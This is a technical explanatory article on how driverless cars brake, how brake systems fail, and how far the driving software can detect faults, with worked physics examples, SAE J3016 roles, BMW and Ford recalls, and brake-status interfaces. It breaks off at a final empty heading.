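# Brake failure in driverless cars and whether the driving software can detect it

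## How a driverless car brakes without a driver

A driverless car is a road vehicle driven by a computer instead of a person. Its brakes are mechanically similar to those of other modern cars, with fluid or electric motors pressing pads against discs. In an ordinary car, the driver presses the brake pedal, notices many brake problems and deals with some of them by hand. A driverless car has to do all of this with its own sensors and computers.

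The driving software is the program that perceives the road, plans the car's path and commands steering, drive and brakes. Laws and standards use the wider term automated driving system (ADS), which also includes the sensors and computers the software uses. The brake controller is the electronic unit in the brake system that turns a braking command into force at the wheels and checks its own parts. The driving software depends completely on the brakes but has only indirect evidence of their condition.

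### From a command to a slower car

A two-tonne driverless car is approaching a red light on a level road (the figures in this example are round ones, for illustration). The planner, the part of the driving software that sets path and speed, outputs a deceleration of, say, 3 metres per second squared. This is an ordinary firm stop, and about a third of what good tyres can deliver on dry asphalt. The planner also needs a value for the car's available deceleration, the hardest braking it can achieve at a given moment, because safe speeds and following distances depend on it.

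A motion controller, also part of the driving software, calculates the force needed for that deceleration. Force is mass times acceleration, so the car needs 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 newtons. The controller then corrects for other forces on the car. On a 5 per cent downhill slope, gravity would push the car forward with roughly 1,000 newtons, so the brakes would have to supply about 7,000.

The request travels over the car's data network to the brake controller, which divides the braking among the wheels. Braking shifts weight forward, so the front brakes usually do more of the work. If the tyres have a radius of 0.35 metres, a braking force of 6,000 newtons at the road requires 6,000 × 0.35 = 2,100 newton-metres of torque in total. If the front axle carries 65 per cent of that, each front brake has to produce about 680 newton-metres.

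A disc brake produces torque by squeezing a disc between two pads:

T = 2 × μ × F × r

Here T is the torque, μ the coefficient of friction between pad and disc, F the force clamping the pads, and r the distance from the wheel's centre to the middle of the pad. With μ at 0.4 and r at 0.14 metres, a torque of 680 newton-metres requires a clamping force of about 6,100 newtons. A hydraulic piston 57 millimetres across produces that force at a fluid pressure of about 24 bar. In a brake without fluid, an electric motor presses the pads with the same force.

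Brake torque makes the wheel turn a little slower than the road passes beneath it. The tyre's tread therefore slips slightly against the road, which creates the friction that slows the car. If the torque is too great for the tyre's grip, the wheel locks.

Sensors measure the brake fluid pressure and the speed of each wheel, and an accelerometer measures how hard the car is slowing. The driving software also estimates the car's speed from cameras, laser rangefinders and satellite positioning. If the car slows at 2.7 m/s² when the target is 3 m/s², the motion controller can request more braking until the car reaches the target.

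Production cars generally do not measure the friction between pad and disc. Suppose repeated hard braking heats all the pads and the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The same 24 bar now produces three quarters of the torque, and the car slows at about 2.25 metres per second squared. The pressure reading stays normal. The loss shows up in the car's motion, but slopes, wet roads and a heavier load can have much the same effect.

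### The hardware

Most cars still have hydraulic brakes. A piston in the master cylinder pushes on brake fluid, which barely compresses, and the fluid carries the pressure through pipes to pistons at the wheels. Two separate circuits serve the wheels, so one leak doesn't necessarily disable all the brakes. Air compresses easily, so a bubble in the pipe absorbs piston movement that would otherwise build pressure.

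The brake booster sits between the pedal and the master cylinder and multiplies the force of the driver's foot. Older boosters use vacuum from the engine. Newer ones use an electric motor, which can also push the master cylinder with no foot on the pedal. This gives driving software a convenient way to apply ordinary hydraulic brakes.

Anti-lock braking and electronic stability control use a block containing valves and a pump, between the master cylinder and the wheels. Anti-lock braking releases and reapplies pressure at a wheel that is about to lock. Stability control brakes single wheels to pull a skidding car back into line. The pump can build pressure by itself, so designers of automated cars can use the block as a second source of braking.

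Electric and hybrid cars also brake with their drive motors. In regenerative braking, the motor runs as a generator, which slows the wheels and charges the battery. A full battery cannot take the charge. The effect also fades at walking pace, so in one common hybrid design the friction brakes take over below about 7 miles per hour. The brake controller blends the two kinds of braking so that passengers feel a single smooth stop. Friction brakes that are used little in daily driving give few signs of a defect, and the first time they have to brake hard may be in an emergency.

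In brake-by-wire, an electronic signal controls the braking force, with no mechanical or hydraulic link from a pedal. Electro-hydraulic versions still use fluid at the wheels, while electro-mechanical versions replace it with a motor at each caliper, the clamp that holds the pads. The electric parking brake, which BMW and Audi introduced in the early 2000s, works in a similar way, with a switch that signals a motor, usually on the rear brakes. If a car has a driver, engineers can keep a mechanical path from the pedal in case the electronics fail. With nobody in the driver's seat to press the pedal, the backup has to be a second electronic path.

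### Fault, failure and latent fault

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a part, from a failure, which is the loss of a function. A fault may or may not cause a failure.

Suppose a rubber seal in one caliper hardens and begins to leak a few drops of fluid a day. The seal has a fault, but nothing has failed yet, because the reservoir above the master cylinder replaces the lost fluid. Pressure builds as usual, and the car stops as well as before. Some weeks later the reservoir runs low and air enters the pipe. The master cylinder's piston has to travel further and further to build pressure, until it cannot build enough. That circuit has now failed, and the car has only the other one to stop with.

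Most brake fluid reservoirs contain a level switch that lights a dashboard lamp when the fluid runs low. Suppose this switch stuck in the "full" position a year ago. Braking did not change, so nobody had reason to suspect the switch. It is a latent fault, meaning one that is neither detected nor noticeable until something else goes wrong, in this case the leaking seal. Either defect alone leaves time for a repair, but together they can disable a brake circuit with no warning from the lamp.

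A fault that a driver could notice can become latent when the driver is removed, even if no part of the brakes changes. A driver whose brake fluid level switch has stuck may still feel the pedal go soft or see a wet patch on the garage floor. In a driverless car, the pipe contains the same air and the pump works harder in the same way, but the fault goes unnoticed unless a sensor picks up the symptom and a program interprets it.

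### What a driver contributes

Drivers use a hydraulic pedal to brake, but they can also feel some faults through it. A spongy pedal suggests air in the fluid, one that sinks slowly under steady pressure suggests a leak, and one that has suddenly gone hard suggests that the booster has stopped working. Drivers also hear worn pads grind, smell overheated ones, feel a warped disc shake the steering wheel, and notice when the car pulls to one side. They can also see the warning lamp, the only one of these signs that is already an electrical signal.

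If the car slows too little, drivers press the pedal harder, sometimes before they understand what is wrong. This helps compensate for reduced friction or a failed booster, because in a conventional system the force of the driver's foot still reaches the brakes. Drivers also pump the pedal, shift to a lower gear or pull the parking brake. A driver who had to press harder remembers it and may take the car to a garage. The motion controller described above also brakes harder when the car slows less than intended, but the correction goes unrecorded unless engineers write a program that logs it and treats it as a symptom.

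Human drivers can miss brake faults. They ignore warning lights, and someone who drives the same car every day adapts to slow wear without noticing. Brake-by-wire has also reduced what drivers can feel. In many of these systems the pedal pushes against a spring unit that imitates the resistance of fluid, so air in the pipes no longer makes it soft. Still, even a mediocre driver is an independent check that shares no wiring, power supply or code with the brake controller.

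### Who has to respond

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, is the usual reference for dividing this work between people and machines. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere a human could drive), and distinguishes three actors: the human user, the driving automation system, and the vehicle's other systems, which on the ordinary reading include the brakes. The level depends on the role that a design gives each actor, not on how well the actor performs it. The current edition (2026), published in September, includes a reminder that it is not a safety standard. A level therefore identifies which actor must respond to a brake fault, but is not evidence that the response will work.

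At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver constantly supervises. The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that defines these levels, gives the example of a bad brake caliper that makes the car pull slightly to the left whenever it brakes in stop-and-go traffic. The driver sees the car drifting out of its lane and either corrects it or switches the system off.

The same edition also describes the same caliper fault in a Level 4 car, where the ADS does all the driving under defined conditions and no human has to step in. The ADS has to recognise the pull, correct the car's position and continue in a reduced "limp-home" mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The two examples clearly show whose duty it is to respond. But the fault is an easy one to detect, since a car that pulls left drifts against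 the lane markings, which the ADS already tracks. The slow leak causes no such drift in its early weeks, and pads that have faded evenly on both sides do not pull the car to either side.

Level 3 lies between the two. The ADS drives, but a "fallback-ready user" must be ready to take over. SAE International specifies that this person must respond to alerts and also to evident vehicle failures that trigger no alert, such as a burst front tyre that pulls the car to the left. The user need not notice mirror glass dropping out of its housing, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the automated driving. The 2026 edition summarises Level 3 as "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

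A slow brake leak differs from both examples because it is hidden, like the mirror glass, and dangerous, like the tyre. In the 2021 table of roles, the Level 3 ADS must find its own failures, while the user is responsible for failures in the vehicle's other systems. The ADS monitors the vehicle's performance only at Levels 4 and 5. Read literally, the table makes nobody responsible for finding a hidden brake fault at Level 3 until it produces an alert or a symptom a person can feel. Manufacturers can close much of this gap by passing the brake controller's warnings to the user, which the definitions allow. Few people face the problem today. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from two models.

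Today's driverless cars, such as the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) starts from these robotaxis to explain why Level 5 is so hard to reach. Riders take no part in the driving, but whoever dispatches the car checks before a trip that it is ready to operate, and fleet staff maintain and repair it, including its brakes. A mechanic can find a leaking seal in the depot, but once the car has left, the ADS alone has to deal with any fault the mechanics missed.

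An essay on J3016 from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society raises the question of whether a brake actuator, the device that applies the force, is part of the ADS, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car would have the same part. The answer matters because the essay judges an ADS by the safest stop that the rest of the vehicle and the road still permit. A broken actuator is a failure of the ADS if the actuator is part of it, and otherwise a constraint under which the ADS must do its best. Either way, a developer who calls a feature Level 4 has promised that no human will be needed to bring the car to the safest stop still possible.

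A driverless car needs replacements for the ways a driver notices brake failure, and some are harder to replace than others. The warning lamp is already a signal that the brake controller can send to the driving software. Where a driver would feel a soft pedal, the car can measure how far a pump or motor must move to reach a given pressure. A weak or crooked stop shows in the car's motion, but slope, load and road surface also affect that motion. Most cars have no obvious substitute for hearing a grinding noise or smelling hot brakes. Which of these replacements must engineers now build in, and how much can the driving software detect with them before it needs the brakes?

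## How brake systems fail and what backs them up

Brake failures differ in how much stopping power they leave and in what a sensor could detect. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) examines how an ordinary hydraulic system with anti-lock brakes and stability control can fail. The study, done for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, produced eight safety goals for the vehicle and 198 requirements for the brake system. A car has only seconds to respond to a sudden loss of braking, but days or weeks to find a gradual loss, which is easier to overlook.

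### Sudden losses

A burst hose empties one hydraulic circuit within a few brake applications. The master cylinder's piston then moves forward without building pressure in that circuit, and the brakes on its wheels stop working. A driver feels the pedal drop, and in a driverless car the booster motor turns much further than usual.

Loss of boost leaves the fluid, pipes and pads intact but takes away most of the braking force. If a driver pushes the pedal with 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-kilogram sack, the pedal's leverage multiplies that by four and the booster by another five, so 5,000 newtons reach the master cylinder. On a piston 24 millimetres across, that produces about 110 bar. Without the booster, the same push produces 22 bar, which would slow the two-tonne car described earlier at a little under 3 metres per second squared, and if nobody presses the pedal there is no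 pressure at all.

A brake controller can also fail completely, for instance because its circuit board cracks. In a conventional car, the valves then spring back to positions that leave an open path from the pedal to the wheels, so the driver keeps plain hydraulic brakes without anti-lock or stability control. That path doesn't help a driverless car, which has no one to press the pedal. Losing a power supply has the same effect on every unit wired to it.

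If only the data link fails, the controller still works but receives no new requests. Engineers have to decide in advance whether it should then hold the last request, release the brakes, or stop the car. Each of these is dangerous in some traffic. Software can also disable brakes whose parts all work, as in cars that Volvo recalled in 2025.

### Gradual losses

Brakes can deteriorate gradually through ageing fluid as well as through a slow leak from a hardened seal. Ordinary brake fluid absorbs moisture from the air, which lowers its boiling point. The car brakes normally for years, until a long descent heats the fluid enough to boil it in a caliper. Vapour compresses as easily as air, so the brakes suddenly lose pressure while the car is still descending.

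Overheated pads recover their friction once they cool, so a mechanic who inspects the car the next morning may find nothing wrong. Water weakens braking less, and only for the first few turns of the wheel, until the pads have wiped the disc dry. Rust has much the same effect on electric cars that rarely use their friction brakes. Worn pads work well until the friction material is nearly gone and metal meets metal.

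### Wrong values, uneven force and unrequested braking

Some faults make the brakes act wrongly even though they can still produce full force. If a pressure sensor reads 10 per cent too high, the controller stops building pressure too early. The car then slows about 10 per cent less than intended, while the controller's readings match the request. A wheel-speed sensor that drops to zero can look like a locked wheel, and anti-lock braking may then release a wheel that was gripping well.

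A seized caliper makes a car brake harder on one side. In the firm stop worked through earlier, each front brake supplied about 680 newton-metres of torque, which gives a force of roughly 1,950 newtons at the road. If one front brake stops working and the front wheels are 1.6 metres apart, the other brake's force acts 0.8 metres from the car's centreline and produces a turning moment of about 1,560 newton-metres. The car swings towards the working brake. Steering can counter this, but it uses tyre grip that the car may also need for braking.

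Brakes can also apply without being commanded. Becker and colleagues include unintended deceleration among the hazards they analysed. A stuck valve or a corrupted request can cause it, and on a motorway the danger is a rear-end collision. A caliper that fails to release causes a milder form of the same problem. It drags and heats its disc, which may make that wheel's brake fade later.

### What can still slow the car

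The oldest backup is to split the hydraulic brakes into two circuits. In US federal regulations (eCFR), a split system is defined as one in which a leak in one circuit must not impair the other. The braking that remains depends on which wheels the working circuit serves.

Take the same two-tonne car, with its weight evenly divided between the axles and a friction coefficient of 0.9 between tyre and road. Many cars have diagonal circuits, each serving one front wheel and the opposite rear wheel. Such a pair carries half the weight, so the most it can achieve is half of 0.9 × 9.81, or about 4.4 metres per second squared. Other cars have one circuit for each axle. If only the rear brakes work, braking shifts weight off the wheels that are doing the work. With a centre of gravity a fifth as high as the wheelbase is long, the rear axle's share of the weight is 0.5 − 0.2a/g, where a is the deceleration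 and g is gravity. The tyres then limit the car to

a/g = 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.2a/g)

which gives about 3.7 metres per second squared. Front brakes alone gain from the same shift and reach about 5.4.

Legal minimums are lower. Under the US standard for cars, the eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, a car with working brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres, an average deceleration of about 5.5 metres per second squared. With one failed circuit or a failed booster, it must stop within 168 metres, an average of about 2.3. Transport Canada's *Light Vehicle Brake Systems* (2025) likewise has separate tests for a partial failure, a failed booster and the parking brake. In the US tests of failed brakes, the driver may push the pedal with up to 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person, so stopping within 168 metres with a failed booster depends partly on the driver's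 strength.

The table compares the backups. Apart from the US test figures, the values are rough calculations for the same illustrative car.

| What still works | Deceleration on a dry, level road (m/s²) | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| All brakes | about 9 | tyre grip |
| Front brakes only | up to 5.4 | heavier load on the front pads |
| One diagonal circuit | up to 4.4 | car pulls to one side |
| Rear brakes only | up to 3.7 | rear wheels lock easily, and the car may spin |
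| Pedal without booster | at least 2.3 (US test average) | needs a foot |
| Stability-control pump | close to normal once pressure has built | slower to build pressure, especially in the cold |
| Electric parking brake | about 1.9 if it just meets the US slope test | rear wheels only, slow to clamp |
| Regenerative braking at 100 kilowatts | 1.8 at 100 km/h, 3.6 at 50 km/h | fades at walking pace, unavailable with a full battery |

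An electric booster and a stability-control pump can back each other up if they sit in separate units. According to the trade site 42how, this is the most common two-box layout and gives driver-assistance systems some brake redundancy. The pump is the weaker of the two. The Brake Report's *Tesla Model Y Clears NHTSA's New Brake-Centric ADAS Tests* reports that industry commenters warned NHTSA that stability-control units can have trouble moving enough brake fluid in the cold, when it thickens. A driverless car that switches to its pump in cold weather may therefore brake later than it did in summer tests, even if it eventually reaches the same pressure.

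Engineers design the parking brake mainly to hold a stationary car. The US test, in the same eCFR standard, uses a 20 per cent slope. Holding a car there takes as much force as slowing it at about 1.9 metres per second squared on level ground. Many parking brakes can slow a car faster than that, but their motors take time to clamp, and they act only on the rear wheels, which carry less weight during a stop.

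The force available from regenerative braking depends on speed because power is force times speed. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a drive motor that can absorb 100 kilowatts supplies 3,600 newtons. At half that speed, the same power allows twice the force, provided the motor and tyres can deliver it. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade studied using the electric powertrain as a backup to slow the car, and using the powertrain's control unit to stand in for a failed brake control unit. Schrade found several promising approaches, but which ones work depends on how powerful the powertrain is and whether it drives one axle or both. A car that relies on its motors for braking also needs another way to hold still on a hill.

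All of these backups except a person pressing the brake pedal need electricity and a valid command. Designers therefore duplicate the power supplies and data networks too, so that a blown fuse or cut cable still leaves one complete path from the computer to the wheels.

### Trucks with air brakes

Heavy trucks brake with compressed air instead of fluid. The air applies the ordinary brakes and also holds back strong springs that act as the parking brake. If the pressure drops far enough, the springs extend and apply the brakes by themselves. A truck that loses all its air therefore stops, but a car that loses all its brake fluid keeps rolling unless something else slows it.

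Spring brakes make the loss of air less dangerous, but a truck that stops by itself may end up across a live lane, and springs that clamp suddenly on a slippery road can lock the wheels. Springs also do little against overheating. On a long descent, a hot brake drum expands away from the shoes and the friction falls, whether air or a spring supplies the force.

Many newer trucks control their air brakes electronically and fall back on ordinary air pressure if the electronics fail. That fallback normally relies on a driver pressing the pedal. Behere, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Functional Brake Architecture for Autonomous Heavy Commercial Vehicles*, proposed a replacement that reuses parts already on the truck. They modified the parking brake to act as a second brake that could monitor the main system and intervene. Using fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations of faults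 that could cause a loss of braking, they found no single part whose failure would be enough. They estimated roughly a tenfold gain in reliability. Both results come from analyzing the design, and the gain would shrink if one event could disable both brakes.

### When one event disables the backup too

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both the main brake unit and its backup. If each unit fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in a given hour is 1 in 10 billion. If one failure in a hundred instead comes from something the units share, such as a battery, and disables both, the chance rises to 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. The calculation assumes that the backup was still working when the main unit failed.

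The US definition of a split hydraulic system in the eCFR makes an exception for the structural failure of a housing common to both circuits, so even a system that meets the definition can have a shared weakness. Shared electronics create a similar weakness, as in a recall of BMW cars.

Continental, a German supplier, makes an integrated brake that combines the booster, anti-lock braking and stability control in one module. In a car with separate units, the stability-control pump could take over from a failed booster, but in the recalled BMWs a single defect could reduce the power assistance and also disable the anti-lock and stability functions. BMW reported the defect in its mandatory recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-104* (2024), which covers 266,716 vehicles in the United States. BMW estimated that 1 per cent of them had the defect.

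The fault came from production anomalies at the supplier, which could interfere with the electrical signal to the sensor that tracks the position of the module's motor, according to BMW Group's *Integrated Brake (IB) Chronology* (2024). The car detected the problem and showed a warning lamp and a message. The driver could still brake mechanically through the pedal, the car still divided braking between the front and rear wheels, and the parking brake came on automatically to help. Up to February 2024, BMW had counted 459 warranty claims that were or might be related to the fault, and it knew of no accidents.

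BMW widened the recall in August 2024 after receiving warranty claims for cars outside the original range. Worldwide, the measures affected more than 1.5 million vehicles, as Ullrich reported in *BMW Group adjusts guidance for 2024 financial year*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-739* (2024) covers 11,579 vehicles that may have been repaired with a faulty module. By April 2026, BMW had repaired 243,841 of the 266,716 vehicles in recall 24V104, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V104* (2026).

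### Recalls of other electronic brakes

A much smaller BMW recall covers 309 vehicles that may have a gap in a weld inside the integrated brake's motor, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-697*. The weld may break under strong braking, leaving the front wheels with only unassisted pedal braking and the rear wheels with only the parking brake. BMW found the defect when two modules failed tests at the end of a production line in Shenyang, and it knew of no customer complaints. The warning lamp lights when the brake malfunctions, which for this defect could be in the middle of an emergency stop.

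Ford's larger recall, in July 2025, covered 312,120 pickups and sport utility vehicles with an electric booster made by Bosch. The fault is set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025):

1. The supply voltage to the booster dips briefly and recovers, a normal but infrequent disturbance.
2. The recovery causes a momentary surge of current.
3. The surge exceeds the limit of the booster's over-current monitor, and the motor shuts down.
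4. Boost stays off until somebody switches the vehicle off and the module completes a "sleep cycle".

The vehicle detects the loss at once, lights three warning lamps and sounds an alert. The driver can still brake, but the pedal travels further and the car takes longer to stop. Ford knew of 37 warranty claims and one alleged low-speed crash, with no injuries. It concluded that affected vehicles still met the federal brake standards, which is consistent with a test done with a failed booster and a driver pressing the pedal hard.

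The shutdown can also happen while a driver-assistance feature is requesting braking. Of these cases, this is the closest to driverless operation, because the software loses the motor it was braking with. The power disturbance also makes a shared supply a practical concern, since two identical boosters on the same supply could both shut down after the same dip. Separate batteries would keep one dip from affecting both boosters, and a backup of a different design would be less likely to have the same over-current limit.

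Ford's second booster recall, in December 2025, covered only 679 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* (2025), Ford attributed the loss of boost to variations between resistors in a chip. The mismatch was within specification, but it could trigger the booster's fail-safe mode by mistake. The front brakes then worked without boost, and the electric parking brake supplied extra braking at the rear. The vehicle gave the same warnings as in the earlier recall. Ford knew of three warranty claims and no accidents.

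In all four recalls, the car could report the loss after it happened, and much of the remaining braking depended on the driver pushing the pedal. The parking brake also helped in both BMW recalls and in Ford's smaller one, but it brakes only the rear wheels. None of these vehicles was driverless, so the recalls give no failure rate for robotaxi brakes.

Recall filings are a skewed sample of brake failures. Ford found affected trucks by searching data from its connected vehicles for the relevant trouble code, and BMW began its larger inquiry after field monitoring showed a rising trend. A defect that triggers no trouble code or warning light is much less likely to lead to a recall, so the filings are weak evidence of how often brakes fail unnoticed.

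### What developers say about redundancy

In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) wrote that Waymo specifies duplicate braking and steering actuators because of the failure rates seen in available systems without duplicates. They wrote that a driverless car's automated driving system must detect a partial braking failure and still keep enough control to reach a safe stop. They also described redundant power systems and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

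When the paper appeared, nearly all of Waymo's passenger vehicles were Chrysler Pacifica minivans, and the company was only beginning to add the Jaguar I-Pace. The paper is therefore more useful as a record of the design principle than as a description of the robotaxis on the road in 2026. Its account of the actuators gives no deceleration figure for the backup. The version of Daimler Truck's Freightliner Cascadia intended for driverless use takes a similar approach, with duplicate braking and steering systems.

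A second actuator gives the car another way to stop, but the car must first detect that the main one has failed. The brake controller does much of this detection because it has the most direct access to measurements of the pressures, currents and motor positions inside the brakes.

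## What the brake system checks itself and reports to the driving software

The brake controller checks its own sensors, hydraulics and computer many times a second and sends the driving software a short message with the results. Engineers rate these checks by their diagnostic coverage, the share of a part's dangerous failures that its monitoring detects. The driving software can miss a fault because no check covers it or the message leaves out what a check found.

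### Checking the sensors

A typical pressure sensor outputs 0.5 volts at zero pressure and 4.5 volts at the top of its scale. A range check rejects readings outside those limits, such as the 0 volts that a broken wire produces. It does not detect the fault in the sensor described earlier that reads 10 per cent too high, because a reading of 26 bar instead of 24 is still within the limits.

A second sensor on the same fluid catches that error. If one reads 24 bar and the other 26, at least one is wrong, but the controller needs further evidence, such as the current in the booster motor, to tell which. The comparison fails when both sensors are wrong in the same way, perhaps because a single faulty voltage regulator powers both.

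*Winning Through Simplicity* (2024), on a driverless car for a student racing competition, shows why one sensor may not be enough. The car's emergency brake runs on compressed air, and the tanks must be empty before the car switches to manual mode. The designers found that they needed at least two pressure sensors to guarantee this. One possible fault they list is a sensor stuck at a constant wrong value, which could make a full tank look empty.

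### Comparing motor position with fluid pressure

In a car with an electric booster, the motor turns a screw that pushes the master cylinder's piston. The controller can therefore use the motor's position to work out how much fluid the piston has moved, and compare that with the pressure. Even in a healthy car, the hoses stretch and the pads compress a little as the pressure rises. If the brakes need 4 cubic centimetres of fluid to reach 24 bar, a piston 24 millimetres across has to travel about 9 millimetres.

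If 2 cubic centimetres of air have entered the pipe, raising the pressure from atmospheric to 24 bar above atmospheric compresses the air to about a twenty-fifth of its volume. The piston has to push in another 1.9 cubic centimetres of fluid, so it travels about 13 millimetres instead of 9. This 4-millimetre difference is a residual, the gap between what a model predicts and what a sensor measures.

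Air in the circuit adds a fixed amount of piston travel, but a leak, or in the extreme case a burst hose, makes the piston keep moving. If there is no leak, the piston stays still while holding 24 bar. If the circuit is losing a tenth of a cubic centimetre a second, the piston creeps forward by about 0.2 millimetres a second to hold the same pressure.

Researchers test leak detection by creating leaks on purpose. *Adaptive super-twisting observer for fault reconstruction in electro-hydraulic systems* (2020) describes an experiment on a laboratory cylinder with position and pressure sensors. In an internal leak, fluid passed from one side of the piston to the other, and in an external leak it drained back to the reservoir. The rig was general hydraulic equipment, not a brake, but the same distinction applies to cars. An external leak eventually lowers the fluid level and trips the reservoir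 switch. Fluid that slips past a worn seal inside the master cylinder stays in the system and doesn't trip the switch, so a slow creep of the piston is the better clue.

The comparison misses a leak of a few drops a day because the loss during one stop is too small to measure. The controller also has to allow for normal variation, since hot pads compress differently and cornering can push the caliper pistons back. If it tolerates 25 per cent extra travel, it misses a bubble of about 1 cubic centimetre. It also misses faded pads, which affect the car's motion but neither reading.

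The time pressure takes to build is another clue. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023), on the hydraulics that tilt turbine blades, links slow build-up to a pump that delivers too little fluid. The same test could apply to a car's stability-control pump, but the controller would have to allow for cold fluid.

### Checking the computer

Processor self-tests write patterns into memory and read them back, or run a calculation with a known answer. Many safety processors also have two cores that run the same instructions while a circuit compares the results. These tests detect a damaged memory cell or a core that calculates wrongly. They don't detect programming mistakes, because both cores run the same wrong instruction and get the same result.

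A watchdog timer detects a program that has stopped running. The program has to reset the timer every few milliseconds. If the program hangs, the timer runs out, and the watchdog restarts the processor or switches it off. A simple watchdog doesn't detect a program that calculates the wrong brake pressure but still resets the timer on schedule.

### Testing at start-up

Some parts do nothing during normal driving, so the controller tests them before a trip. With the car stationary, it can run the backup pump, open and close the valves, and check that the pressure rises and falls as it should. This catches a stuck valve or a pump that has already failed. It misses faults that appear only under heat or hard braking, like the weak weld in one of the BMW recalls, and anything that breaks after the car sets off.

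Start-up tests are most useful for finding latent faults in the backup brake. Suppose the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, and a test every 20 hours finds every fault. A failed backup then goes unnoticed for 10 hours on average, so the chance that it has failed at any moment is about 1 in 10,000. If the test finds only 90 per cent of the faults, and a yearly inspection after 4,000 hours of driving finds the rest, the chance rises to roughly 1 in 500. Most of that risk comes from faults the test cannot detect, so testing more often would barely reduce it.

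### What the message contains

The simplest report is a status flag, a single value that stands for normal or faulty. A fault code adds detail by identifying the test that failed, but the cause may lie outside the part being tested. Toyota papers in an investigation file held by NHTSA describe an inquiry into returned brake boosters with the code C1247. The investigators suspected a plausibility error in the control logic for one sensor, and an August 2005 test confirmed that a change to the logic had an effect. Another code could appear after a particular sequence:

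1. The battery lost power and somebody turned the steering wheel sharply.
2. The car drove in a straight line for more than a minute without stopping.
3. The driver switched off within a second of coming to a halt.

The controller can send flags and codes in an "alive" message, or heartbeat, at fixed intervals, say every 10 milliseconds. The message also contains a counter that rises by one each time and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and if its result doesn't match the checksum, the message has been corrupted. If the counter has stopped, the sender is repeating old data, and if the counter skips a number, a message has been lost. These checks catch transmission errors, but they don't detect a wrong pressure value in a correctly formed message.

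A controller that has lost power cannot send a fault code. If the driving software kept using the last status it received, it would treat a dead brake as normal for the rest of the trip. The software therefore has to treat missing messages as a failure after a short timeout. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second but less than 1 metre in the time it takes to miss three messages. If only a cable has broken, the car can still check and command the brakes over a duplicate network.

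### Why "fault: yes" is not enough

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road, 120 metres from a stationary queue, when one brake circuit fails and reduces its available deceleration to 4 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 96 metres, so it can stop in its lane if it starts braking at once.

If the brake controller reports only that there is a fault, the planner has to assume how much braking remains. Assuming the 2.3 m/s² that US rules require after a partial failure gives a stopping distance of 168 metres from 100 km/h, and the car may swerve unnecessarily. Assuming full braking of 9 m/s² gives 43 metres, and the car may brake far too late. If the controller also reports the available deceleration, such as 4 m/s², the planner can correctly decide when to brake and whether to swerve.

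The brake controller can't work out alone how quickly the car can slow down. It can estimate how much force the remaining hardware will produce, but on ice the tyres may allow a deceleration of only 1 metre per second squared, whatever the brakes can do. The driving software therefore also has to estimate the road's grip, and plan for the lower of the two limits.

### What published interfaces report

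Toyota has published a detailed interface between a car and driving software from another company. Its patent *Vehicle* contains a 2019 draft for vehicles such as the Sienna minivan, to which a developer attaches an "autonomous driving kit" of sensors and computers. A later patent application, *Autonomous Driving System, Vehicle Control Interface, and Vehicle* (2023), contains a newer edition.

JASPAR, a Japanese industry consortium, published a third interface in its *AD/ADAS Vehicle Motion Control Interface Specification* (2020). Toyota, Honda and Bosch helped write it. The specification covers driver assistance, so a human driver is still present.

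| Interface | Brake status | Figure for braking capability |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, 2019 draft | normal; failure detected | estimated maximum deceleration, with details undecided and no value in some conditions |
| Toyota, 2023 edition | normal; deterioration detected | estimated maximum deceleration |
| JASPAR, 2020 | initialising; calibrating; normal; under protection control; invalid (before confirmation); failure (confirmed) | limits on the whole vehicle's acceleration, but none from the brake unit |

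JASPAR's "invalid (before confirmation)" state is useful because it separates a suspected fault from a confirmed one, so the software could slow the car while the controller repeats its test. But none of the six states includes a quantity. In the same specification, the powertrain reports the highest and lowest torque it can currently deliver, but the brake unit does not. The brake unit does report an estimate of the torque it is producing, but if it calculates that from fluid pressure and an assumed pad friction, the estimate would stay normal when the pads fade.

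Toyota's estimated maximum deceleration is close to what a planner needs. The 2019 draft links it to the brake status but leaves the details "T.B.D." According to the draft, the vehicle cannot always provide a value because of its own state or the road. The vehicle can also send a more general signal asking the driving software to do nothing, arrange maintenance, return to the garage or stop immediately. This signal indicates how urgent the problem is, but not how hard the car can brake.

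Under the draft's architecture document, the car should keep more than 0.3 g of braking (about 2.9 metres per second squared) after any single failure, and the functions needed for a safe stop should keep working for 15 seconds. The planned stop normally uses less than 0.2 g. Braking at 0.2 g for 15 seconds would slow the car by about 106 km/h, so a car travelling faster than that would have to brake harder to stop in time. The guarantee does not cover a second failure during the stop.

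The status signals mostly leave out gradual loss of performance. In the 2019 draft, steering has a third state for a temporary loss of performance, for example from heat. The brakes have no such state, although heat weakens them too. By 2023 the steering signal also had only two values. MPAI, a standards body, has added wear and overheating to its brake-state data type for automated vehicles, but the values are still labels, not amounts of braking force.

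### When one company builds the car and another the software

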